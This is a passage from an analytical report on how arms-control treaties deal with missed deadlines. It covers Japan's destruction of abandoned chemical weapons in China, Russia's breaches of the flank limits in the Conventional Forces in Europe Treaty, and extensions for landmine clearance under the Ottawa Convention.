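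When China reports a new find, Japan's Foreign Ministry sends a team to confirm that the weapons are Japanese. The Cabinet Office then excavates them, stores them and moves them to a destruction plant. In a paper for other OPCW members, Japan explained that most items are badly corroded or deformed, and that many operations in northern China stop in winter. People once hoped to automate the digging, but workers at Haerbaling still recover the shells by hand, one at a time. In May 2026, agent leaking from a shell injured personnel there, according to the minutes of the Cabinet Office's expert advisory panel, *第２６回遺棄化学兵器処理事業に関する有識者会議* (2026).

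The United States knew how many tonnes of chemical weapons it had in its depots, so its percentage milestones had a clear meaning. Japan finds out how many weapons it has to destroy only as it recovers them. By March 2017 it had destroyed just over 81 per cent of the items it had recovered. Nine years later it had destroyed more than three times as many, but the share was almost the same because it had kept recovering more.

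### Four renewals

The table combines the dates in China's statements with the yearly totals in the Cabinet Office's *遺棄化学兵器処理事業の進捗状況について* (2026), a progress report for the expert panel. The totals are as of the end of March, when Japan's financial year ends.

| Date | What was due | Recovered and destroyed | Council decision that moved the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | All abandoned weapons | None destroyed | July 2006: five more years |
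| April 2012 | All abandoned weapons | 47,189 and 35,203 (March 2012) | February 2012 (EC-67/DEC.6): a new plan, with a 2016 target |
| End of 2016 | Completion under the 2012 plan, by China's account | 56,147 and 45,624 (March 2017) | March 2017: a plan running to 2022 |
| End of 2022 | Haerbaling, and all items declared by the end of 2016 | 98,293 and 65,894 (March 2023) | October 2022 (EC-101/DEC.2): a plan running to 2027 |
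| End of 2027 | Haerbaling, and stored items declared by the end of 2022 | 183,241 and 149,378 (March 2026) | None so far |

Japan destroyed its first items in October 2010, when a mobile plant began work at Nanjing. The current excavation at Haerbaling began in November 2012, seven months after the second deadline. The pandemic stopped all recovery and destruction throughout the 2020 financial year.

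China counts all four earlier dates as deadlines that Japan missed. But the Council postponed three of them before they arrived, and only the 2016 target had passed when it acted. It is therefore less clear that Japan has been in breach than that the United States was. The latest renewal, the OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022), contains no finding of breach. The Council adopted a plan that Japan and China had submitted together.

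Japan must agree on completion dates with China, where the weapons are buried, and the OPCW's Council then adopts them. The United States and Russia, by contrast, could choose their own dates after 2011. Japan also reports regularly on its progress, and in March 2026 the Council was still considering reports under the February 2012 decision.

### The 2022 plan and the 2027 date

The October 2022 plan firmly commits Japan to destroying everything buried or stored at Haerbaling by the end of 2027, along with the items stored elsewhere in China that Japan had declared by the end of 2022. Other tasks have earlier dates, some softened to "best efforts". Japan has already missed several of these dates.

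| Task | Date in the plan | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish destruction at Wuhan | End of 2024 | Finished in the 2025 financial year |
| Finish destruction at Xinzhou or an alternative site | End of 2025 | No land available at Xinzhou; work at Taiyuan due to finish in 2027 |
| Start destruction at Liaoyuan | Early 2026 | Trials of recovery equipment due by the end of 2026, full recovery from 2027 |
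| Plan the excavation of Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun | End of 2023 | Agreed in May 2026 |
| Excavate Mudanjiang, Yichun and Dunhua (best efforts) | End of 2025 | Still under way |

Some of these delays matter much more than others. Wuhan had destroyed all but one of its 3,719 items by March 2025. Liaoyuan is harder because it has 74 tonnes of chemical agent mixed with lime in two underground tanks. Japan chose the technology for it on time, in December 2024, but was still installing recovery equipment when destruction should have begun, as the Cabinet Office's *移動式処理事業等* (2026) describes.

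At Haerbaling the end-2027 date looks attainable, though not certain. In the year to March 2026 Japan recovered 27,369 items there, more than the 21,000 in the previous year's *ハルバ嶺事業*, and destroyed 30,757. It plans to stop digging in September 2027 and finish destruction in November. At its 2025–26 pace it could recover roughly 44,000 more items by then, on top of the 100,163 already recovered. It could destroy about 58,000, including some 16,000 from Haerbaling that are already awaiting destruction. On either calculation, Japan will finish on time if the site originally held no more than about 140,000 items and it gives them priority at the destruction plants. If the true number is near the top of Japan's estimate, the work will be late again.

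Japan will need a further plan even if it meets both of its main commitments, because the 2027 date does not cover items found outside Haerbaling and declared after 2022. Japanese officials told the expert panel that they could not yet foresee a clear end to the work.

The plan also lets the two governments agree on changes before 2027 and submit them to the Council if, for example, the pandemic or another cause that is neither side's fault delays the work. Finding more weapons than expected might qualify, but a shortage of Japanese staff presumably would not.

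### Too little effort or too hard a task

China blames the delays on Japan devoting too little attention and investment to the work. When the Council adopted the 2022 plan, China (2022) complained that Japan sent too few workers, many of them elderly, and that it concentrated on Haerbaling and neglected other places. At Shangzhi, Japan had cleared 125,000 square metres out of about 9.6 million. China calculated that clearing the rest at that pace would take more than 400 years.

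Japan points to its spending and to the difficulty of the work. It had spent about 586.6 billion yen by March 2026. Japan also said in its paper that it had doubled the number of people it sent and that its budget for the 2022 financial year was a record.

The destruction figures support China on one important point: with better equipment, Japan could probably have made much of its recent progress sooner. In October 2022 Japan started up new chambers at Haerbaling with twelve times the capacity of the earlier one of the same type. Over the next three financial years it destroyed about 83,500 items across China, more than in all previous years combined, although the shells had not become any easier to handle. But Japan had installed the chambers in 2021, so the promises in its 2022 plan cannot explain the improvement.

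Recent figures for Japan's spending are harder to compare. *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, put spending for 2025 at 6.8 per cent below the previous year. The Cabinet Office's accounts show that it rose from 49.3 billion to 58.1 billion yen in the 2025 financial year. One figure may refer to the budget and the other to actual spending.

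Each government also blames the other for the lack of information about where the weapons are. China says that Japan has never supplied full and accurate information about burial sites, and that people therefore find the weapons by chance. Japan replies that it handed over wartime records in 1993 and 2005 and interviews with former soldiers in 2006 and 2007. A former head of the Japanese project told the expert panel that China probably had information about the sites but had been reluctant to share it. Outsiders cannot easily check either government's claims, but a reliable timetable would need whatever records either side still has.

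The convention makes Japan alone responsible for the work, but the pace also depends partly on China. Japan could not obtain land at Xinzhou. At Yichun, the Chinese side brought in 32 amphibious excavators from across the country, and it also digs when no Japanese staff are present.

### What China gains from each renewal

China has used the renewals to widen Japan's commitments. The plan that ended in 2022 covered Haerbaling and items declared by the end of 2016. The next plan extended the cut-off for declared items to the end of 2022 and set dates for Liaoyuan and six other named sites. Japan also promised to research better ways of finding weapons underground and underwater, and to keep looking for information on burial sites.

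China argues that Japan must also deal with soil and water polluted by leaking weapons, but the 2022 plan contains no such commitment. China repeated the demand in November 2026, when its delegation in The Hague presented a "responsibility list" that also called for more staff, money and technology, as Shao reports in *中方敦促日本尽快销毁在华遗弃化学武器* (2026). One member of Japan's expert panel urged officials to negotiate a next plan that allows for uncertainty, so that Japan would not face the same criticism again.

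China would gain nothing by suspending the convention toward Japan, since that would weaken the duty it wants Japan to perform. In 2023 it asked the convention's Review Conference to note the fourth missed deadline "with concern" and to urge faster work, but it did not ask for a penalty. China can bargain best when a plan expires and Japan needs China's agreement to a new one.

Between renewals China relies on public pressure, and its tone changes with its wider relationship with Japan. During a visit to Haerbaling in 2017, the Council's chair praised the two countries' cooperation. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, still commended both countries' commitment in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Relations deteriorated sharply from November 2025. A year later, China's Defence Ministry linked the weapons to the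 80th anniversary of the Tokyo war crimes trial and accused the Japanese right of claiming that the weapons had become harmless, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). China also showed a documentary about the weapons at the OPCW conference that week.

Yet the work sped up in the same period. Japan destroyed a record number of items in the year to March 2026, and its officials told the panel that they remained in close contact with their Chinese counterparts. One panel member suspected that China kept the project going because China benefits from it. Most of China's specific complaints also predate the latest quarrel, so bad relations better explain why the complaints are prominent than what they are about.

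At the November 2026 conference, the Chinese delegation warned that Japan risked missing a fifth deadline and said that Japan had cut the project's budget by 22 per cent from 2025. More than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended China's side event. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quotes the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, as calling the destruction "a difficult task, but one that must be accomplished". Russia's representative, whose own country had been years late, said that Japan had a legal and moral obligation to finish as soon as possible.

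## Conventional forces in Europe: Russia exceeds its limits

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) is a harder test than the chemical weapons cases, because Russia gained a military advantage by missing its deadline. Neither Russia nor the United States gained one by destroying chemical weapons late, and the shells buried in China are useless to Japan. From 17 November 1995, the CFE Treaty limited how many tanks and armoured vehicles Russia could have in the North Caucasus, where it was fighting a war. Russia openly exceeded the limits. The other members raised them and set a new deadline, which Russia also missed, but Russia kept taking part in the treaty until 2007.

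### Limits on numbers and places

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated the treaty to make a surprise attack in Europe much harder. It covered the land between the Atlantic and the Urals and allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters (NTI, 1990). States had 40 months to destroy or convert the surplus, with a quarter of the reductions due within 16 months and 60 per cent within 28. The 40 months began on 17 July 1992, when members started to apply the treaty provisionally, and ended on 16 November 1995. The limits applied from the next day.

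The treaty also restricted ground weapons in a flank zone along the northern and southern edges of the area. Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, told the U.S. Senate in 1997 that Norway and Turkey had feared Soviet forces leaving Central Europe would gather near their borders. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's part of the zone was the Leningrad military district in the north and the North Caucasus district in the south.

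The treaty set ceilings for alliances, not single states. Each alliance could keep 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units in the flank zone. In May 1992 eight former Soviet states met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet share. Russia received 700 tanks, 580 armoured vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces in active units. It could store another 600 tanks, 800 armoured vehicles and 400 artillery pieces in the southern part of the Leningrad district. A history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website gives Russia 1,200 active artillery pieces, but this must be a slip, because the shares of the former Warsaw Pact states add up to the treaty's 6,000 only if Russia's is 1,280.

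These ceilings were tight. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, notes that the zone covered more than half of European Russia but could hold no more than a fifth of the country's treaty-limited weapons. Russia could keep about fifteen times as many armoured vehicles in the small Kaliningrad region as in the whole zone. Only Russia and Ukraine had such limits on where they could put weapons inside their own borders.

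A state could comply with a flank ceiling by moving weapons elsewhere, without destroying any. Russia therefore could not blame untried technology or unfinished destruction plants, as the states that missed their deadlines under the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Moving units and building new bases for them would have cost money, but the main obstacle was that the Russian army wanted its forces where they were.

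### Two years of refused requests

Russia gave long notice. In June 1993 its defence minister, Pavel Grachev, declared that the flank limits had to change. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, he wanted to exempt 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured vehicles and 820 artillery pieces so that the army could field another mechanised division. President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the American, German, French and British leaders that September. Ten days later a Russian ambassador, Vyacheslav Kulebyakin, made the request to all the members. He cited a fundamental change of circumstances, a legal doctrine that rarely helps states that miss deadlines.

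Ukraine supported Russia because the flank rule forced Ukraine to base 60 per cent of its army on 40 per cent of its territory. NATO governments replied that they would not change a treaty while states were still carrying it out. Turkey and Norway, which bordered the Russian districts, objected most strongly, and the Turkish foreign minister warned of an arms race in the Caucasus. In February 1994, Russian officers briefed the Joint Consultative Group, the members' standing committee in Vienna, on the weapons they intended to deploy. The committee took no action on Russia's requests that year.

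On 10 December 1994 Russia attacked separatist forces in Chechnya, in the North Caucasus, and within a month it had sent more than 40,000 soldiers and police. By the spring its deployments far exceeded the southern limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It* reports that in May 1995 President Bill Clinton insisted that Russia meet the November date and save any request for changes until a review conference the following spring. Turkey threatened to send troops to its north-eastern border. On 1 June the Russian command announced it would station a new army, the 58th, in the North Caucasus. A permanent formation suggested that the excess would outlast the fighting. Wallner reached a similar conclusion from Russia's lack of interest in the loopholes Western governments kept offering.

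According to the U.S. arms control agency, Russia had about 3,000 tanks, 5,500 armoured vehicles and 3,000 artillery pieces in its flank regions by September 1995. The number of armoured vehicles was roughly four times the total Russia was allowed there, including those in storage.

### The date passes

In mid-September, two months before the deadline, NATO changed its position. It offered to remove the regions of Pskov, Novgorod and Vologda from the northern flank zone and Volgograd and Astrakhan from the southern one, as well as Odessa in Ukraine. Weapons in these areas would then count against the looser limits for the interior. In return, Russia would stay in the treaty, accept more inspections and supply more information.

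Accounts of Russia's reply conflict. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, Russia "categorically" rejected the plan and every other compromise that autumn. In Wallner's account, Russia accepted the plan in principle and then, in October, proposed a different map that excluded St. Petersburg, Krasnodar and Stavropol from the zone. After meeting the American defence secretary, Grachev announced a compromise that kept St. Petersburg in the zone but removed most of the south from it. Turkey resisted this compromise, and Finland and the Baltic states had reservations. Wallner's account better explains why the talks continued so close to the deadline, but in both accounts Russia turned down an offer that would have legalised much of its excess.

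On 17 November 1995 the 30 members issued a joint statement that identified the states that had not met their obligations, including Russia, and set out principles for redrawing the flank zone. Wallner reports that the members had agreed to describe Russia's failure as only a "technical" violation. This was more candid than the 2011 decision on chemical weapons, which avoided the word "violation" altogether. But Dunay and Zellner note in *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty* that the treaty does not recognise technical violations as a separate class, so the label had no legal basis.

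Belarus also missed the deadline. It had stopped destroying weapons in February 1995 because it could not afford the work, and resumed in October after Germany promised support and the first technical aid arrived. Aid was effective because Belarus lacked the means to comply, but similar aid would not have persuaded Russia to thin out its forces in the middle of a war.

Elsewhere Russia had largely done what the treaty required. Slocombe credits it with destroying or converting over 11,000 weapons on schedule, about a fifth of the total for all members. In *Statement on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, issued on the day of the deadline, Clinton (1995) celebrated the destruction of more than 50,000 items and treated the flanks as a problem that was being solved. The other members had a strong reason not to suspend the treaty toward Russia, because they would have lost inspections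 inside the country whose forces worried them most.

### The bargain of May 1996

The review conference opened in Vienna on 15 May 1996 and reached agreement in its final hours on 31 May. The Federation of American Scientists' *Addendum to Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Related Documents* (1996) contains the resulting text, usually called the Flank Document. It removed Pskov, Volgograd, Astrakhan, the eastern part of Rostov and a repair depot at Kushchevskaya from Russia's flank zone, and Odessa from Ukraine's. Russia's old ceilings still applied, but only to the smaller remaining zone. New, higher ceilings covered the whole of the original zone. The table lists the old and new ceilings, as given in Walkling's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*.

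| Russian limits in the original flank zone, active and stored | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the 1990 treaty and the Tashkent division | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| From 31 May 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| From 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |

The 1996 row was a freeze at the level Russia had reported that January, which was well below the American estimate of the previous September. Part of the gap may come from how Russia counted. Wallner found that its flank data for 1995 left out naval infantry, a paratroop regiment and equipment in areas it expected to be removed from the zone.

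The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996) calculated that Russia would have to remove just 97 tanks, 697 armoured vehicles and 22 artillery pieces by 31 May 1999. This slightly understates Russia's obligation, because the forces it kept in the smaller zone also had to fit under the old ceilings. Still, the limit on armoured vehicles in the original zone rose to nearly 2.7 times its previous level.

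Other members received more information in exchange. Russia had to report on its flank forces every six months after the annual exchange of data, and every three months for Kushchevskaya. It had to accept up to ten additional inspections a year in the areas leaving the zone and at sites with weapons it had listed for removal. Separate caps on armoured vehicles, such as 600 in Pskov and 552 in Volgograd, prevented Russia from massing them in one place. But the inspecting state had to pay for each extra inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states that miss their deadlines pay for the inspections of their own sites. The bargain imposed almost no penalty on Russia for missing the date.

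Legally, the Flank Document began as an accommodation and later had the effect of an amendment. The freeze and the inspections started at once provisionally, but the new map could not take effect until all 30 states approved it. In the meantime, the United States held that Russia was still exceeding its legal limits, according to the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997). The members had set 15 December 1996 as the target for approval, but moved it to 15 May 1997, when the document took effect.

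American officials defended the bargain as the way to preserve the treaty. Slocombe argued that continued Russian non-compliance would have undermined the flank rules and possibly the treaty itself. A British minister told Parliament that the conference had "resolved" the problem of Russia's non-compliance (Hansard (1996)). The members could have pursued a similar bargain in 1993 or 1994, when Russia was asking for relief and had not yet missed the deadline. Because they waited, they made concessions to a state already in breach, which other states could reasonably see as a reward for non-compliance.

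### The neighbours' objections

The Flank Document gave Russia two further ways to fit its forces under the limits, both to its neighbours' disadvantage. Russia could make full use of temporary deployments outside its territory, and it could negotiate to take over part of the quotas that other former Soviet states had received at Tashkent. The text required free negotiation and respect for sovereignty, but this gave little protection to Moldova, where Russia already had troops without the government's consent.

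Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia attached statements to the conference's final document, which Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997) reproduces. Ukraine declared that Russia's rights under the new limits did not extend to Crimea or to the Mykolaiv, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions. Moldova said that its constitution makes it neutral and that it could not allow even a temporary deployment. Georgia insisted that any agreement on deployments or quotas must respect its sovereignty and constitution. The conference chairman stated that neither the deployment nor the quota provisions would apply to Azerbaijan. Russia replied that Ukraine's statement would "in no way impede" the document.

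Because the new map needed every member's approval, the four states could press for firmer assurances over the following year. The United States and Azerbaijan signed a joint statement that foreign forces could enter a country only with its freely expressed consent. The U.S. Senate approved the Flank Document on 14 May 1997 on condition that NATO affirm the same rule. The Senate also found that Russian forces were already on other members' territory without their full agreement, RFE/RL reported. Senator Joseph Biden asked officials, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?" He suspected that the administration was making concessions in the Caucasus in return for Russia's tolerance of NATO's expansion.

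Moldova's parliament approved the document on the last possible day, after its foreign ministry advised that the Senate's conditions met the country's concerns (Jamestown Foundation). Georgia's parliament added that it would not regard the flank question as finally decided. Russia had already stated that other states' reservations and interpretations did not affect its rights (depositary's record in Verdragenbank, *Final document of the first conference to review the operation*).

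The assurances did not remove the Russian troops already abroad. The neighbours' fears proved justified when Russia went to war with Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The change to tank ceilings is not to blame for those wars. But the large powers had largely decided among themselves how to handle Russia's missed deadline, while most of the risk fell on smaller states that had not caused the delay.

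### Weapons left to rust east of the Urals

Russia missed another deadline at the end of 1995. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had moved more than 50,000 weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covers. This was legal, but it looked like evasion. Several states held up ratification over this and a related Soviet attempt to exempt weapons by assigning them to naval and other units. In June 1991 the Soviet government pledged to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by 31 December 1995. The pledge was not part of the treaty, and it provided for no inspections, only "sufficient visible evidence" that the weapons were gone.

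According to Wallner, Russia took over the pledge and met about a third of it on time. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the other members that the work was too expensive and asked for three more years. He also said the weapons posed no threat because weather and neglect had made them useless. The members did not agree to his request, but at the May 1996 conference they accepted a new Russian declaration that moved the date to 2000.

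The new terms let Russia destroy tanks and armoured vehicles by leaving them exposed to the weather with their hatches and engine covers raised. Russia could invite foreign experts, at their own expense, to examine a sample before scrapping. If it destroyed too few tanks, it could substitute extra armoured vehicles for up to 2,300 of them and destroy the missing tanks later, depending partly on "the availability of financial resources". The conference chairman stated that this phrase did not affect other arms control obligations, evidently because some members worried that a state could cite lack of money under those as well.

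This was a sensible response to a real inability to comply. If the weapons were really rusting, the other states got most of what they wanted by a cheaper method. The arrangement was risky because those states could not inspect the sites freely and had to rely on the samples, visits and documents that Russia offered as proof.

### Russia exceeds the new limits

Russia missed the new flank deadline of 31 May 1999. From figures Russia supplied on 1 July, the American delegation in Vienna concluded that Russian active forces were over the limits by 159 tanks and 1,512 armoured vehicles.

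By then the members had already agreed in principle to raise the armoured vehicle limit again. Since January 1997 they had been negotiating an adapted treaty that would set ceilings for individual states instead of for two alliances, one of which no longer existed. In January 1999 Turkey, acting for NATO, accepted that Russia could have 2,140 armoured vehicles in the reduced flank zone instead of 1,380. All the members endorsed the figure on 30 March. Dunay and Zellner conclude that Russia was already applying the March ceilings, although these had no legal force. This fits the figures if the American delegation measured the excess against the ceiling of 580 for active units, since Russia would then have had 2,092 armoured vehicles, just under the new limit.

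Dunay and Zellner quote a Western negotiator who described the increase as a trade in which Russia gave NATO more room for manoeuvre in Central Europe. Even Turkey agreed to it, though in 1993 it had been among the firmest opponents of any change.

The 30 members signed the adapted treaty in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. A second war in Chechnya had begun by then, and the Arms Control Association reported that Russian armoured vehicles were well above even the new ceiling. In 2002 Russia declared that it was within the adapted limits. By its own account, Russia met the flank limits more than six years after the original deadline, and after the members had loosened them twice.

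### The Istanbul commitments and the end of the treaty

At the Istanbul summit Russia also promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to close its bases at Vaziani and Gudauta in Georgia by July 2001. The preamble of the adapted treaty, printed in Tractatenblad (2001), the Dutch treaty series, refers to "political commitments", so these dates did not bind Russia in the way the treaty's limits did.

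NATO members nevertheless refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and the treaty could not take effect without all 30 ratifications. By 2007 the dispute had narrowed to the Transnistria region of Moldova and the Gudauta base in Abkhazia, a separatist region of Georgia. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia had completed ratification, according to NTI, while Ukraine had ratified but not deposited the papers. Russia called the link between ratification and withdrawal "illegitimate" and "invented". NATO states were within their rights, since no state has to ratify a treaty, but their refusal kept the old treaty in force. That treaty had flank limits that Russia disliked, and it did not cover the new NATO members on the Baltic, which could join only the adapted version.

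In 2006 Russia proposed bringing the adapted treaty into force by the end of 2007, but NATO members rejected the plan. An emergency conference in June 2007 also failed. On 14 July Russia gave notice that it would suspend the treaty after 150 days, and on 12 December it stopped supplying data and accepting inspections.

The other members disputed Russia's right to suspend the treaty. The treaty has a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and Britain reserved the right to treat suspension as an "unlawful, material breach". Russia replied in 2008 that the right to withdraw permanently must include a lesser right to suspend participation temporarily. The argument has some logic, but it would let a state remain a member and keep its voice in decisions while the others continued to limit their forces. Russia did this, staying in the Joint Consultative Group until March 2015.

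NATO members waited four years before they responded in kind. In November 2011 the United States, its allies, Georgia and Moldova stopped giving Russia data, notifications and access for inspections. They still observed the numerical limits and met their obligations to all the other parties. Britain said it hoped the step would "encourage" Russia to return. The response was proportionate and easy to reverse, as the law of countermeasures requires, but Russia did not return. In May 2023 Russia moved to leave the treaty altogether, and NATO members suspended their participation that December.

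### What the 1996 bargain bought

Supporters of the bargain can argue that it preserved the treaty for a decade when the treaty would probably have collapsed without it. The Russian military repeatedly threatened to withdraw in 1995, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Alexander Konovalov, a Moscow defence analyst, warned the Los Angeles Times that declaring Russia a violator would cause the treaty's "complete destruction". Instead, inspections continued. Members had carried out 2,351 by the missed deadline in November 1995 and almost 4,000 by 1999. A collapse would have prevented the roughly 1,600 inspections made in between.

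The claim is weaker for the destruction of weapons. Members had already destroyed more than 50,000 by the deadline. The total was above 58,000 when the review conference met and above 60,000 in 1999, so the bargain could have secured only a small part of it. It is also uncertain whether Russia would have left. Slocombe reports that its government's official position was that it would carry out every other part of the treaty in good faith.

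Critics saw a dangerous precedent from the start, and the events of 1999 support their view. Dunay and Zellner warned that members must never let a violation become the basis for further demands. Russia exceeded the flank limits in 1995 and obtained higher ones, then exceeded those while a further increase was awaiting signature. War in Chechnya does not excuse the July 1999 figures, because the first war had ended in 1996 and the second had not yet started. Russia appears to have learned that it could act on a promised limit before that limit became law.

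Russia does not seem to have applied the lesson to the rest of the treaty, at least at first. In January 1997 it was below its national ceiling in all five categories, with 5,541 tanks against a limit of 6,400, for example. Russia stayed in the treaty after Western governments gave way on the flanks, but suspended its participation after they held firm on Georgia and Moldova. This does not prove that firmness caused the suspension, because NATO had expanded and relations had worsened in the meantime, but it weakens the case that firmness in 1996 would have saved the treaty.

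Russian government records could show which reading is closer to the truth. If Yeltsin's government had decided in 1995 to withdraw unless the limits changed, the bargain made all the later inspections possible. If it had planned to stay, NATO made concessions for inspections it would have received anyway. Papers from 1999 would matter as much, because they might show whether commanders kept the extra vehicles in place for military reasons or because they expected the other members to give way again. Records from 2007 would be useful if they showed whether officials cited the flank dispute when they weighed the likely consequences of suspension.

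## Landmines: extensions as a routine procedure

The CFE Treaty had no rule for giving Russia more time, so its members bargained with Russia while it was already in breach. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, lets members extend one of its two deadlines. It bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. Members must destroy their stockpiled mines within four years and clear the mined land under their control within ten. They can get extra time only for clearing land, but they can ask for it repeatedly.

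The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, so most of the evidence concerns less powerful states. The treaty has no permanent inspection body, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of campaign groups, monitors compliance instead. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* puts Russia's stockpile at 26.5 million anti-personnel mines, the United States' at 3 million and China's at less than 5 million. Britain is the clearest example of a major state that joined and then needed more time.

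### Why only one deadline can move

In the treaty text published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), Articles 4 and 5 both require states to act "as soon as possible". Their deadlines of four and ten years are outer limits, so a state that does nothing until the last year may already have broken the treaty.

Article 5 lets a state that cannot clear its land in time apply to the members' annual meeting or to a review conference, which they hold about every five years. The request must set out:

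- how much more time the state wants
- why it needs the time, including the work done so far, the money and equipment available and the obstacles it has met
- what the delay will mean for people, the economy and the environment

The members can grant an extension of up to ten years by a majority of those present and voting. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the landmine treaty lets a state apply again when its extension runs out, but the state must then report what it did during that extension.

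The stricter rule for stockpiles makes sense because governments usually know what is in their depots but often do not know how much of their land is mined. In 2024 members released about 1,115 square kilometres of suspect land for normal use, but had physically cleared only about 170 square kilometres of it. They removed most of the rest from their lists after concluding that it held no mines. Ethiopia alone removed about 600 square kilometres this way.

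Many states that had declared their land clear have since discovered old mined areas or are facing new ones, according to *Article 5*, a page from the secretariat of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. The treaty's members therefore agreed that such a state must tell the others promptly and clear the land as soon as possible. If it cannot finish before the next formal meeting, it should request a new deadline, even if its original one expired years ago.

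### Four states with overdue stockpiles

By 2025, 94 of the 96 members that had declared stockpiles had destroyed them, more than 55 million mines in total. But four states missed the four-year deadline by a wide margin, and two of them still have not finished.

| State | Deadline | Finished | Stockpile left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1 March 2008 | June 2011 | None |
| Belarus | 1 March 2008 | April 2017 | None |
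| Greece | 1 March 2008 | Not yet | 261,347 at the end of 2024 |
| Ukraine | 1 June 2010 | Not yet | 3,364,433 declared for 2024 |

Belarus and Ukraine had a real technical problem because most of their mines were PFMs, small plastic devices filled with liquid explosive that only a specialised plant can destroy safely. The European Union paid for the destruction in Belarus. Ukraine has destroyed 3.4 million mines, just over half its original stock, but has reported the same number remaining since 2020. It now says it will destroy the rest once the war with Russia ends and it has recovered its territory.

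Greece has less excuse. In 2023 it hired a Croatian company to destroy its mines, and in 2024 it sent the company more than 106,000 of them, but work stopped at the start of 2025 while the company improved its plant. Destruction had resumed by December 2025, but the ICBL complained that month that Greece still could not name a completion date, more than seventeen years after its deadline.

The members have been more candid about these delays than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were in 2011. A document for their 2025 meeting from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), describes both Greece and Ukraine as "in non-compliance". But the members have imposed no penalty, and Article 4 has no procedure for approving a new timetable. A political action plan from 2019 urges late states to present a plan with dates. Greece can ignore that request without further legal consequence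 because it is already in breach.

### How members handle a request for more time

Cambodia has used the procedure three times to get more time to deal with its mined land. Its original ten-year deadline expired in January 2010, and two extensions moved it to the end of 2025. In 2023 it released 328 square kilometres, close to its target of 345. The next year it released only 100 of a planned 168, because people kept finding mined areas that were not in its records. It asked for five more years and submitted a revised request in September 2025, with a plan to release 130 square kilometres in 2026 and 78.5 in each of the following four years. The Cambodian state news agency AKP reported in *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025) that members approved the request unanimously that December.

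Much of the scrutiny happens before the vote. A committee of member states analyses each request, and states often revise their requests or add information. Ethiopia, South Sudan and Burkina Faso revised theirs in 2025. The committee also contacts states whose deadlines are approaching. In January 2025 it wrote to Croatia, Ecuador and Oman to ask whether they were ready to declare completion, according to its report on the UNODA (2025) site. Croatia answered within weeks that it was on track, and Oman declared in March that it had finished. Ecuador later asked for two more years.

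Extensions have become normal. By 2011, 22 of 44 affected states had received at least one. By October 2025, 30 of the 32 states still working to a clearance deadline had done so, and the other two, Palestine and Sri Lanka, were still within their first ten years. The 30 states had received a total of 92 extensions, with five each for Chad, Cyprus, Eritrea, Niger and Zimbabwe.

The ICBL's list of these extensions shows no refusals. Some were very short, such as two months for Guinea-Bissau and three for Ecuador, but the states may have requested short extensions rather than had longer requests cut by members. Afghanistan, for example, asked for only two years in 2022 because it wanted time to see how its demining sector would develop.

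States do finish under this system, though slowly. By December 2025, 31 members had cleared all their known mined areas, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), and Croatia became the 32nd in March 2026. Croatia's first deadline was in 2009, but two extensions kept it out of breach for the next seventeen years, unlike the United States during its long delay over chemical weapons.

### Britain and the Falkland Islands

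Britain's ten-year deadline for clearing its mines was 1 March 2009. Since the treaty took effect, it had cleared none of the mines left in the Falkland Islands from its 1982 war with Argentina. In 2008 it asked for another ten years, the longest extension the treaty allows. It argued that the minefields were fenced and had caused no civilian casualties, and that clearing them could damage fragile ground.

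Campaigners and some other members criticised Britain because it was wealthy, faced no fighting on the Falkland Islands and had still not started clearing the mines. The members granted the full ten-year extension it had requested but asked it to explain by mid-2010 how the work was going. Britain began a pilot project at four sites in 2009. It obtained five more years in 2018 and finished in November 2020, more than three years before its new deadline of 1 March 2024.

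Clearance took about eleven years once Britain started. At the same pace, a start in 1999, when the treaty took effect, would have meant finishing in about 2010, with only a short extension. The delay was therefore mostly a choice. The extension procedure may still have helped, because Britain had to explain its inaction in public and then began work within about a year. The delay did little harm, since the minefields were fenced and few people lived nearby. Tolerating a similar delay would be harder to defend where farmers need the land.

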